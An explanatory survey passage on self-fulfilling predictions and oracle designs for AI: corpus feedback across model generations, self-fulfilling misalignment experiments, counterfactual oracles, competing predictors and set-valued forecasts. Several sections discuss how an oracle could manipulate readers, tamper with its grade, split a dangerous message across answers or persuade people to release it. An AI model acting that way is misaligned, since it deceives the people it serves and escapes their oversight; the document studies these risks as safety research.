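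The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings when another model removed harmful conversations from the data, but it then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

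The users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues call the conversations about first-time harmful actions unrealistic. The conversations that produced these results were also only one or two turns long. When they tried to optimise over up to ten turns, training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour noticeably. Feedback given within minutes cannot directly reward a prediction for coming true months later. The user would have to return to rate it.

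### Text written by earlier models

Each new training corpus contains text by earlier models and by people those models influenced. Every model still trains offline, but its answers can enter the next model's corpus, so the feedback runs from one generation of models to the next.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, worked out what happens if each new corpus mixes fresh text from a stable source, such as human writing, with text by the latest model. Suppose a claim has a frequency h in human writing, the current model gives it a probability p, and models write a share λ of the corpus. A model that fits this corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of

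next p = (1 − λ)h + λp.

This has the same form as the response function in the first bank example. Suppose 20 percent of human writers make the claim and half the corpus comes from models. If a model makes the claim 60 percent of the time, its successors will make it 40, 30 and 25 percent of the time, so the error, measured from the human rate, halves with each generation. If models write 90 percent of the corpus, the error shrinks by a tenth per generation and takes about seven generations to halve, and if they write all of it, the error doesn't shrink at all.

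The share of fresh human writing in each new batch can decline and still eventually correct the error, if it declines slowly enough. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error goes to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error remains forever. Correction is also slower if developers keep all their old data. When half of each new batch is human writing, developers who keep everything must increase the total number of rounds about a hundredfold to cut the error to a tenth. If they discard old data, they need only three or four more rounds.

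Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data and models that reproduce the corpus frequencies exactly. Li and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the second assumption, because tuned models produce a narrower range of text. We can represent this roughly by squaring and rescaling each model's probabilities before it writes. If 40 percent of human writers make a claim and half the corpus comes from models, the claim's frequency in the corpus will then settle at 25 percent.

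With 80 percent model-written text, the same calculation has three fixed points, at about 9, 53 and 86 percent. The middle one is unstable. Later models would approach 9 percent if the first model learned the human frequency of 40 percent, but 86 percent if it started at 60 percent. An accident in an early model could therefore determine which claim was usual in later models' output, just as the starting forecast determined the outcome in the newspaper's bank-run example. These figures depend on the assumed sharpening, but they show that Hardt's reassuring result can fail when models produce less varied text than they were trained on.

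A model's predictions may also change what people write. Suppose an early model forecasts a bank run, depositors believe it, and newspapers report the bank's failure. The next training corpus will contain both the forecast and the failure, and a model that fits this corpus may become more confident in forecasting runs on similar banks. Predictions can gradually become self-fulfilling in this way without anyone rewarding a model for causing a failure. Developers would reward such influence only if they kept the models whose influence had made later corpora easiest to predict.

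### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a separate effect with a similar name, "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they credit to a 2025 post by Alex Turner. The idea is that a model learns how AI systems behave from what people write about AI systems that deceive or seize power, and then behaves that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

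The people's prediction comes true through the training data. Nobody rewards them or the model for the prediction's accuracy, and the model doesn't need to know that anyone will read its answers. Using a fixed corpus doesn't prevent this, because the fitting term alone is enough to teach the model the pattern.

The software also turns the model's prediction about the assistant into the assistant's behaviour. If the model gives a harmful action a 45 percent chance and the program samples from its probabilities, the assistant will choose that action 45 percent of the time. In this narrow case f(p) = p, so every prediction is a fixed point. Predicting a well-behaved assistant is therefore no more accurate than predicting a harmful one, and the corpus strongly influences which one the model predicts.

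Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of their data. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered the model one aligned and one misaligned action. There were two sets of questions, and the invented documents covered situations from only one of them.

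| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 percent, and a model choosing at random would score 50. The increase also disappeared in situations the documents hadn't covered. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which is stronger evidence that ordinary text contributes to the problem.

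Tice and colleagues then trained all four versions as assistants in the same way. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had read extra good examples chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time on the covered situations, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version that had read extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may have made such behaviour easier to remove in later training.

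## How does a counterfactual oracle remove the incentive, and what does that cost?

A fixed corpus contains no cases where someone was about to act on the model's answer, so it doesn't determine what the model will do in those cases. A counterfactual oracle is meant to address this. It keeps learning from real questions that people ask it, but an answer is scored only when nobody reads it, so influencing readers never improves the oracle's score. The drawback is that its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them.

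### The design

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the design in 2017. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw determines whether people will see the answer. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of erasure, which means that nobody ever sees it. In the other 99 percent of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the software shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. If erasure happens, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

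Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. Write E for erasure, and let I_E equal 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

If erasure has probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected score given erasure, plus (1 − ε) times zero. Multiplying by ε doesn't change which answer is best, so the oracle should choose whichever answer has the best expected score given erasure. For the squared-error rule, S = −(F − o)², that expected score is

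−(o − m)² − v,

where m is the average of F when nobody reads the answer and v is its variance. Since nobody reads o in those cases, o can't change m or v. The oracle can only reduce the first term, and it does best by setting o equal to m. This is E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure.

The response function is therefore constant whenever the oracle is scored, as it is with a fixed corpus, and even trial-and-error learning can improve the score only by making predictions more accurate.

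This works only if the oracle can neither predict nor affect the draw. If it could predict that people would read its answer, its expected reward would be zero whatever it said, so the reward would not constrain the answer. Under squared error, a graded answer never earns more than zero, so the oracle would also have an incentive to get its answer read rather than graded.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The answer affects events only in the first copy, and the reward depends only on events in the second, so no path leads from the answer through the world to the reward.

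### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody reads the forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. When people read it, each company earns 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of its forecast profit.

If the oracle announces a profit of 6 for the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is 10.5.

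| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Profit if nobody reads it | Squared error when graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 6 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 |

The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error went to zero on those but not on published ones. Once fully trained, it correctly predicts what a company would earn if the forecast stayed hidden, but most forecasts are published. By the formula, every profitable company then earns 30 percent more than its published forecast. Further training can't reduce this error because the network never learns from published forecasts.

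The network could not plan or manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates the derivation but doesn't test whether a capable oracle would avoid manipulating its readers. Armstrong's 2019 simulation came a little closer to testing this, because it included a way to cheat that worked only if someone read the answer.

A reader who knows how the public reacts can correct the forecast from 6 to 7.8. The corrected forecast is accurate only if the reader keeps it private, because publishing 7.8 would raise the profit again, to 8.88.

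The design also limits which questions people can ask. The automated system must grade the answer without help, so people have to specify the question precisely in advance. If they ask the oracle whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment whenever its answer is erased, or the oracle will learn nothing useful about treatments.

Within those limits, the design makes some otherwise risky rewards safe to use. In one that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, the oracle reports the most likely outcome and its probability, and receives a larger reward when that probability is higher. If the forecast were public, this would reward the oracle for choosing a forecast that makes some outcome nearly certain. A hidden forecast can't affect the outcome, so the oracle reports the one that was already most likely.

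### Random selection as a training method

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed a closely related idea for supervising machines that act. His *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a hypothetical system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery, and makes far too many decisions for a person to check. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001 percent of the time. If it comes up heads, a person judges the case, taking hours if necessary. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

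At this rate, a system making a million decisions a day would consult somebody about ten times. Christiano argues against reducing the probability to zero because a person who stepped in once a century would forget how to do the job, and because the predictor needs some real judgements to learn from.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano connects this to ordinary machine learning. Developers normally train a system on collected data and then deploy it, and it may fail because the cases it meets in use differ from the ones it trained on. Under counterfactual oversight, any case might become a training case, and the training cases are chosen at random after the system has responded. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between them and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave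 well on the others.

This guarantee is about how often the oracle fails, and a rare failure can still reach people before training corrects it. Suppose an oracle gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, and the software hides 1 percent of answers. Over a million questions, we should expect 100 disastrous answers, of which people will read about 99.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, combined the two ideas in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In Dai's version, erasure means that the software has selected the current question for training. The oracle learns by supervised training on correct answers that people or instruments produce without any influence from its output. People may look at the question while they work out the correct answer, but not at the oracle's answer. Training continues during use, so the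 oracle can adjust as the world changes, though it may perform badly while it adjusts.

If a predictor keeps training while in use, its answers can normally affect its training data. A counterfactual oracle prevents this by training only on a random share of answers that are kept hidden, and it can still learn from new events. The *FutureWorld* forecasting system already does part of this, because it stores each forecast unread until the outcome arrives. It would become a counterfactual oracle if its developers published most of the forecasts and trained only on a random share that they kept hidden.

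Armstrong later showed, in answer to a question from Christiano, that the design doesn't need a reward at all. A sequence predictor reads a history of observations and its own past predictions, and predicts the next observation. Whenever erasure happens, the software adds a special marker to the history. To get a counterfactual answer, the user adds the marker and asks what comes next. If no information leaks, the next observation has the same probability whatever the prediction was:

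P(next observation | history, marker, prediction) = P(next observation | history, marker, any other prediction).

Armstrong suggested running the predictor with and without the marker to estimate how much its prediction would influence events. For the company in the example, the two predictions might be 6 and 10.5. But the prediction without the marker has to be self-fulfilling, and there may be several such predictions.

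### When there is more than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer does little good if people then read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict that they will, and its best answer would then be the outcome it expects if people read the second oracle's forecast.

The company example shows how completely this can undo the design. Suppose two investment firms each have a counterfactual oracle, each hides 1 percent of its answers independently, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it can see. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the second's is public 99 percent of the time. If both oracles give the same answer o, it must satisfy

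o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. That is almost exactly the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, although each firm followed the design correctly. If the firms used the same random draw, so that they always hid their answers together, both oracles would answer 6.

Hudson and Treutlein expect this to happen even with a single oracle, because its operators will want an answer to every question. After an erasure, the operators may reword the question or ask a closely related one, and so reveal the hidden information.

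Asking again is harmful when the forecast itself shifts the outcome, as it does with the companies. But if a person will succeed unless somebody predicts failure, both oracles will correctly predict success, so asking again does no harm.

One remedy is to have the oracle predict a world where no oracles exist. But people in that world would still want answers, so they might build an oracle, and the real oracle would have to predict its answers. A reader proposed assuming instead that nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions. Either assumption would avoid the loop, but developers can't create such a world at random 1 percent of the time, so they have no outcomes to train on. Hudson and Treutlein also suggest imagining a much simpler oracle in place of the real one. If the simple oracle always forecast 8 for the company, the real one would answer 4.2 + 0.6 × 8 = 9. The real oracle then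 has only one right answer, but somebody has to choose the simple oracle.

### The cost of hiding answers

An oracle that hides 1 percent of its answers needs a million questions to get 10,000 graded answers. Hiding a larger share speeds up learning but leaves more people without an answer they wanted.

Commenters on the design also worried that the zero rewards for public answers could mislead a learning algorithm. Supervised gradient descent makes no change when the reward is zero regardless of the answer, but a trial-and-error learner would get zero reward for good and bad answers alike 99 times in 100, which makes the useful signal hard to detect. Dai's solution was to skip the update on questions with public answers. Developers could also train the oracle on past data first and use the hidden questions only to keep it up to date.

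The same trade-off arises in medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If statisticians later update the score using these patients' outcomes, the warning signs will look less dangerous than they are, because the women who had them were treated. The new score may then fail to flag similar women.

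Their remedy is to withhold the score from a random group of patients, whose doctors follow the best practice available without it, and to update the score using data from that group alone. Using patients who had a score but happened to go untreated isn't enough. Likewise, occasions when people chose to ignore an oracle's answer are no substitute for occasions when the software hid it at random.

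Patients in the group lose the benefit of the score, and some will develop pre-eclampsia as a result. But a very small group makes the score inaccurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen group grows only as N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population a thousand times larger therefore has about a hundred times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person. This is encouraging for an oracle with many similar questions, since the share of answers it must hide can shrink as the number of questions grows, but it doesn't help with a question that comes up only once.

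Withholding an answer is most harmful when the answer is a warning. To train an oracle to warn of dam failures, its operators must occasionally withhold a warning and let the automated system record whether the dam fails. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this by erasing answers only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning. People then receive every answer, but there are no real cases of withheld answers against which to check the oracle's predictions.

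### Tampering with the grade

In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption that an oracle can't influence its own grade. The physical machine that computes the loss also stores the oracle's output. If the only protection is that the grading system is hard to hack, people are still running something that looks for ways to hurt them.

Dai thought the risk should at least be much smaller if the software only stores the output in memory and measures its distance from an independently produced answer. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to tamper. An oracle that hacked its grade to zero would stop receiving updates, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way. In Christiano's view, Turner's concern was about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the objective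 its developers trained it on.

Dai considered two possible models. One tries to minimise the true distance between its answer and the correct one, and the other tries to minimise the number that the grading machine reports. They behave identically until one of them gets a chance to hack the machine, so developers can't tell them apart from their grades alone. Even the first model could reduce the true distance by breaking out and changing the outcome to match its answer. The developers would want a model that minimises the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and concluded that the problem was harder than it had first seemed.

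Hiding answers at random ensures that the model earns no reward from ordinary influence on readers, which is an improvement over training on public answers. But it doesn't ensure that training produces a model whose only goal is a good grade on the current question. As Hudson and Treutlein note, a model whose goals include getting easier questions later could still distort a public answer to get them. Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't prevent this if its goals also include good performance by later copies of itself.

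A public answer might also contain a harmful message by accident, since nothing penalises harm itself. Commenters thought this very unlikely, because hardly any random strings would persuade people to release a machine and training doesn't favour those that would. Dai listed further problems, including an oracle that expects a hostile government or AI to take over its training signal and so gives answers to suit that future controller. Dai therefore thought it wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call the design safe.

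### Answers about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, rejects the counterfactual question itself. People consult an oracle to help them decide what to do, but once they read the answer, the premise that nobody will read it is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. A founder who asks whether her start-up will succeed wants to know its chances after she and her investors have seen the forecast.

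For warnings, though, the world where nobody reads the prediction is usually the right one to describe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If a dam has a 90 percent chance of failing unless somebody repairs it, announcing that risk prompts the repair that makes the prediction wrong.

A self-consistent forecast can be worse in such cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the risk score is higher. A score of 30 percent might be self-consistent, because it prompts moderate treatment that brings the risk to 30 percent. But a doctor deciding how much treatment the patient needs would rather know that the risk without treatment is 50 percent.

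So the design suits people who are deciding whether to intervene and need to know what will happen if they don't. It doesn't suit people who must prepare for what happens after everyone has heard the forecast, such as a hospital estimating how many beds it will need once the public has reacted to a predicted epidemic.

### Old text as a set of hidden answers

As Jozdien's comparison suggests, training a language model on an old corpus resembles training a counterfactual oracle whose every answer is hidden, but without the random draw. Hudson and Treutlein note that a counterfactual oracle trains on questions whose answers people would almost certainly have read if the draw had gone the other way. This directly trains it to ignore its influence in situations where it has some, which training a language model on old documents does not do.

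Training on a corpus can't correct the model described earlier, which gives self-fulfilling answers only when a prompt shows that people are about to act on them. If developers instead deployed it and hid a random 1 percent of its forecasts, it would forecast 10.5 for the company that earns 6. Its squared error would be 20.25 whenever that forecast was hidden, so training would correct the model.

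The draw in a counterfactual oracle also makes it useless for the model to look for signs that people will read its answer, because hidden and public questions look the same when it answers. But a language model can often tell the archive from real use by the date or the layout of a chat, so its good behaviour on the archive doesn't give the same guarantee about real use.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a related approach that also does without the random draw. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its published answers never influence its training or the choice of later predictors. Their argument for safety is probabilistic, whereas the random draw provides a guarantee. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They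 assume such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and prove that training is then unlikely to find one, as long as no training signal pushes it towards them.

### Prompts that assume no reader

A user can't add random hiding to a model that somebody else has finished training, but can ask it what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the model answers that question as asked, this has the same benefit as hiding the answer. The answer can't affect the outcome in the world it describes, so there is only one correct forecast rather than a choice of fixed points. Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting such a world makes significant progress towards a predictor that doesn't use its influence.

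But the prompt changes only the question, not what the model learned. Nobody can check the answer, because the user has read it and the world in which nobody reads it will never occur. Whether the model predicts as if it had no readers depends on how well it follows an instruction to ignore something it has learned.

Experiments on a similar instruction are discouraging. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only information from before 2023. Some outcomes were known before the models' training data ended, so a model might remember them, while no model could have known the others. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets of questions, but it removed only 48 percent of the difference in performance.

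A comparison between two models is evidence that the remembered questions weren't simply easier. On questions resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, had 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, they scored about the same.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning didn't solve the problem. Over 98 percent of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the models' knowledge of those events still improved their forecasts. The gap was larger in models trained for reasoning. Li and colleagues tested knowledge of past events, and ignoring a future reader may be easier or harder than ignoring a remembered fact. But their results show that a model can appear to accept a hypothetical premise while its answer still depends on information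 it was told to ignore. A forecast that begins "assuming nobody reads this" could likewise depend on its readers.

A model that follows the prompt perfectly may create a different problem. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told that its output was ignored might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and then predict what that AI would write. They suggest having people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then telling the model that this number came up. Chance then explains why the answer went unread, much as it does with an erasure.

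The model still has only the user's text as evidence that the number was random. Suppose an honest generator produces the "ignore" number 1 percent of the time, and the model initially gives a 0.1 percent chance that somebody has rigged the generator to produce it every time. Once the model learns that the number came up, Bayes's rule raises the chance of rigging to about 9 percent. If an honest generator produced the number 10 percent of the time, the chance would rise only to about 1 percent, so committing to ignore answers more often makes the premise less suspicious.

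Other models cause the same problem as a second oracle, because people in the imagined world may still read their answers. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI systems, and they are generally pessimistic about prompts that only ask the model to assume people ignore its output. Forecasts about the imagined world become less useful to the person who asked as that world gets further from the real one.

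## What other designs have been proposed?

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence its readers, but its forecasts describe a world where nobody reads them. Other researchers have looked for designs that let people read every answer. Some of these designs restrict the answers or change the scoring, while others aim to make the predictor indifferent to the effects of its answers.

### A short list of safe answers

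Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a list that people have judged safe in advance. The list could be as short as "yes" and "no". They make the worst-case assumption that some message would persuade people to release the oracle and that the oracle could find it. Even then, the oracle couldn't send that message unless it was on the list. To allow more varied answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

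Armstrong's 2019 simulation shows the benefit of limiting an oracle to a short list of possible answers. The oracle with 101 possible answers found the one that exploited the grading, but the oracle with only 11 didn't have that answer available.

People read an oracle's answer, and even a single "yes" could start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose outcomes don't depend on the answer, or that are "top answer preserving". A question has this property if the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best when the oracle gives it.

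Suppose the oracle must predict which of three companies' shares will rise most over the next week. Its reward is 1 if the company it names comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. Without a prediction, the shares would rise by 5, 3 and 1 percent. If naming a company adds one percentage point to its rise, the oracle gets the highest reward by naming the company that would have come first anyway. Naming the runner-up would increase that company's rise only to 4 percent, so it would still come second and the reward would be 0.5.

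If naming a company adds five points instead, whichever company the oracle names will come first. All three answers earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor naming the company that would have won anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the answer determines the outcome. Users can avoid them only if they already know roughly how strongly people will react to the answer.

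Some useful questions also have answers that can only be graded by comparison. If the oracle recommends a research project and people fund only that one, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results.

People must settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. Suppose designers have checked all 32 possible five-bit messages and trust them, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can grade the halves only together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message that the designers never checked, and both would benefit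 when people read it.

A single oracle could do the same if it cares about its total reward over many questions. The design therefore needs an oracle that cares only about the reward for its current answer, and restricting the list does not make an oracle care only about that.

### Predictors that compete

A single forecaster that predicts the result of each action a reader might take can improve its score by influencing which action the reader chooses. In the earlier example, where two options had success chances of 50 and 25 percent, the forecaster scored better by making the 50 percent option look bad.

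In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson removes this incentive by making at least two predictors compete. Each predictor's score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors.

Here s is a strictly proper scoring rule, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action the reader took, and q is the true probability. The predictors' scores always add up to zero. If the reader chooses a more predictable action, every honest predictor's score under s alone rises by the same amount, so none gains an advantage over the others.

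The reader also has to use the forecasts in a suitable way. In Hudson's main version, an "optimistic" reader considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and then picks the best action. The table applies this method to the two options, using the logarithmic rule. Predictors are honest except where the table shows otherwise.

| Forecasts | Option chosen | First predictor's expected score |
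|---|---|---|
| Both predictors are honest | Better | 0 |
| The first gives the better option 20% | Better | −0.22 |
| The first gives the worse option 60% | Worse | −0.25 |
| Both give the better option 20% | Worse | 0 |

In the last row, the predictors have together misled the reader, but either could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast of 50 percent. The reader would then choose the better option, and the other predictor would lose points for its false forecast.

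Hudson proved that this works in general for an optimistic reader with two or more predictors. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the reader takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor accurately forecasts that action's results. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, but predictors gain nothing by making them wrong. Hudson also proved that any rule that guarantees this and treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike must be zero-sum, so an incentive for honest conditional forecasts is unlikely to arise by accident.

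The list of actions must be detailed, because a predictor can still influence choices that the list leaves open. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The predictor could then encourage them to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Longer lists are manageable because the reader can compare one half with the other and repeat with the better half, which takes only ten comparisons for 1,024 actions.

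The theorem assumes that all the predictors have the true probabilities, and it can fail if one has better information than another. Suppose the first predictor correctly estimates that option X has a 50 percent chance of success and option Y has 10 percent, while its rival estimates and reports 40 and 45 percent. If the first predictor reports its true estimates, the reader chooses X and the predictor gains about 0.02. If it reports only 44 percent for X, the reader chooses Y because of the rival's forecast, and the first predictor gains about 0.29 because its own forecast for Y is accurate. It scores better by steering the reader towards the option its rival estimates least accurately. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future work.

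Hudson tested the method in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. Hudson trained the predictors with gradients that deliberately included the effect of their forecasts on the reader's choice, which ordinary supervised training leaves out.

Predictors without a competitor became the most accurate about the action the reader chose, because they steered the reader towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the reader's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the reader's results both kept improving.

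One version of the training used a frozen copy of the predictor as its rival. The two always make the same forecast, so their scores are equal whichever action the reader takes, and the predictor gains nothing by changing that action. This has nearly the same effect as a stop-gradient, and the two methods behaved alike in the experiment. Another version produced two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of the network. When Hudson applied it to predictors that had already learned to influence the reader's action, it removed this behavior faster and more completely than training in which forecasts had no influence. This is encouraging evidence that the predictors needn't agree exactly, but the network and its world were tiny.

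The method also needs one decision-maker to choose among the actions, but in a bank run thousands of depositors react separately. Forecasting what would happen with and without a deposit guarantee from the central bank could stop a predictor from steering the central bank, but the forecasts could still influence the depositors.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig accepts that the oracle's answers will influence events and tries to remove its choice among self-fulfilling answers. When the founder asks about her start-up, a forecast of a 10, 80 or 90 percent chance of success would prove accurate if the oracle gave it, and the chance is 40 percent if the oracle says nothing. The oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule instead of choosing one number.

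The set C must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here f(C′) is the true chance of success after people adopt the set C′ as their forecast, and the empty set stands for silence. The true chance must lie within the original answer however readers narrow that answer down. Each value in the answer must also be the true chance that results from some way of narrowing it.

Several sets may meet this condition, so the oracle reports the smallest. Enlarging C can only add to the reactions on the right-hand side of the equation, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a solution that is contained in all the others. Brouwer's theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used, shows only that at least one correct forecast exists, not which one to report.

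For a yes-or-no event, Heitzig proves a simple formula for oracles that must answer with an interval. The proof assumes that f is continuous for single forecasts, that a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, and that the reaction to a range always falls within the range of reactions to the numbers in it. The interval runs from the chance if the oracle says nothing to the fixed point that a forecaster would reach by starting there and repeatedly revising. For the founder, the forecasts start at 40 percent, fall to 31, 23, 17 and 14, and approach 10. The oracle therefore reports 10 to 40 percent, leaving out 80 and 90 because revision from 40 never reaches them.

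The same method gives the following answers for earlier examples, if reactions to ranges behave as the formula assumes.

| Question | Result if the oracle is silent | Accurate public forecasts | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding campaign | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Company profit | 6 | 10.5 | 6 to 10.5 |
| Favourite wins the election | 80% | 73.4% | 69% to 80% |
| Bank run, calm depositors | 50% | 10%, 60%, 90% | 10% to 50% |
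| Bank run, nervous depositors | 65% | 10%, 60%, 90% | 65% to 90% |

The election needs a separate calculation because a higher forecast lowers the favourite's chance of winning. With no forecast, that chance is 80 percent. Announcing 80 percent lowers it to 69 percent, and announcing any figure between 69 and 80 percent gives a chance within the same range.

The range is less informative when the forecast has more influence on the outcome. If the forecast has no influence, the range shrinks to the ordinary forecast. For the company, it runs from the counterfactual oracle's answer to the self-fulfilling one, so a reader can learn how much publication could change the profit but not what the profit will be. For the bank, depositors can learn little more than which side of 60 percent they are on.

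The range can also be awkward to report. Heitzig considers a founder who is unsettled by ambiguity, so a wide range pulls her chance of success towards 40 percent. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one runs from 10 to about 26 percent, plus scattered points up to 40 percent. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast gives 10 to 90 percent, which treats all the possible outcomes alike but would hardly help the founder decide anything.

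A model can still influence the result under a fixed rule. If it estimates a 59 percent chance of a bank run if nothing is published, the reported range is 10 to 59 percent, but if it estimates 61 percent, the range is 61 to 90. Near such a threshold, a small error or deliberate distortion could determine whether the newspaper reassures or alarms its readers.

Heitzig proposes having a neural network estimate the reaction to each possible report while a separate program searches for the smallest set. Developers could then grade the network on outcomes with an ordinary proper scoring rule, as long as no gradient passes back through the search. But only the report that people read produces an outcome, so the network must estimate the reactions to all the others without data on them. Heitzig leaves open how to train it to do this.

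### A predictor that doesn't know it exists

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (July 2019), Steven Byrnes proposed a predictor whose model of the world contains nothing marked as itself. It might learn from the news that a research project is running an AI on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it is that AI.

A system can influence the world on purpose only if it knows what it is doing and what effects that has. For example, it might know that it has written a 1 to a certain part of memory, and that programmers change their behaviour when they see a 1 there. Hiding the effects is very difficult because a good predictor learns a great deal about the world. Byrnes hoped to hide the system's knowledge of its own actions, perhaps by labelling some of the program's variables as self-knowledge and keeping them out of the world model.

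Users would then ask about the world instead of addressing the system. To find a cure for cancer, they would request the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The scenario might describe scientists combining two therapies, and the users could try that combination. If the oracle became famous, a later scenario might describe scientists consulting it, so Byrnes suggested asking for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles. He also noticed that a scenario could leave out an important detail, such as the fact that the treatment starts a plague, and recommended follow-up questions about side effects.

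Commenters agreed that a self-unaware system would probably be safer but doubted that anyone could build it. One argued that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training would tend to produce a self-model in a GPT-style system. The same commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Byrnes conceded that the definition was imprecise and corrected two of the post's examples.

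About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" and thought it might make the world model worse, since a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. His new proposal instead fixed the training data in advance, stopped all learning before use, and allowed only questions about worlds without advanced AI. Byrnes later added notes saying he was less confident in part of this argument and no longer excited about the approach.

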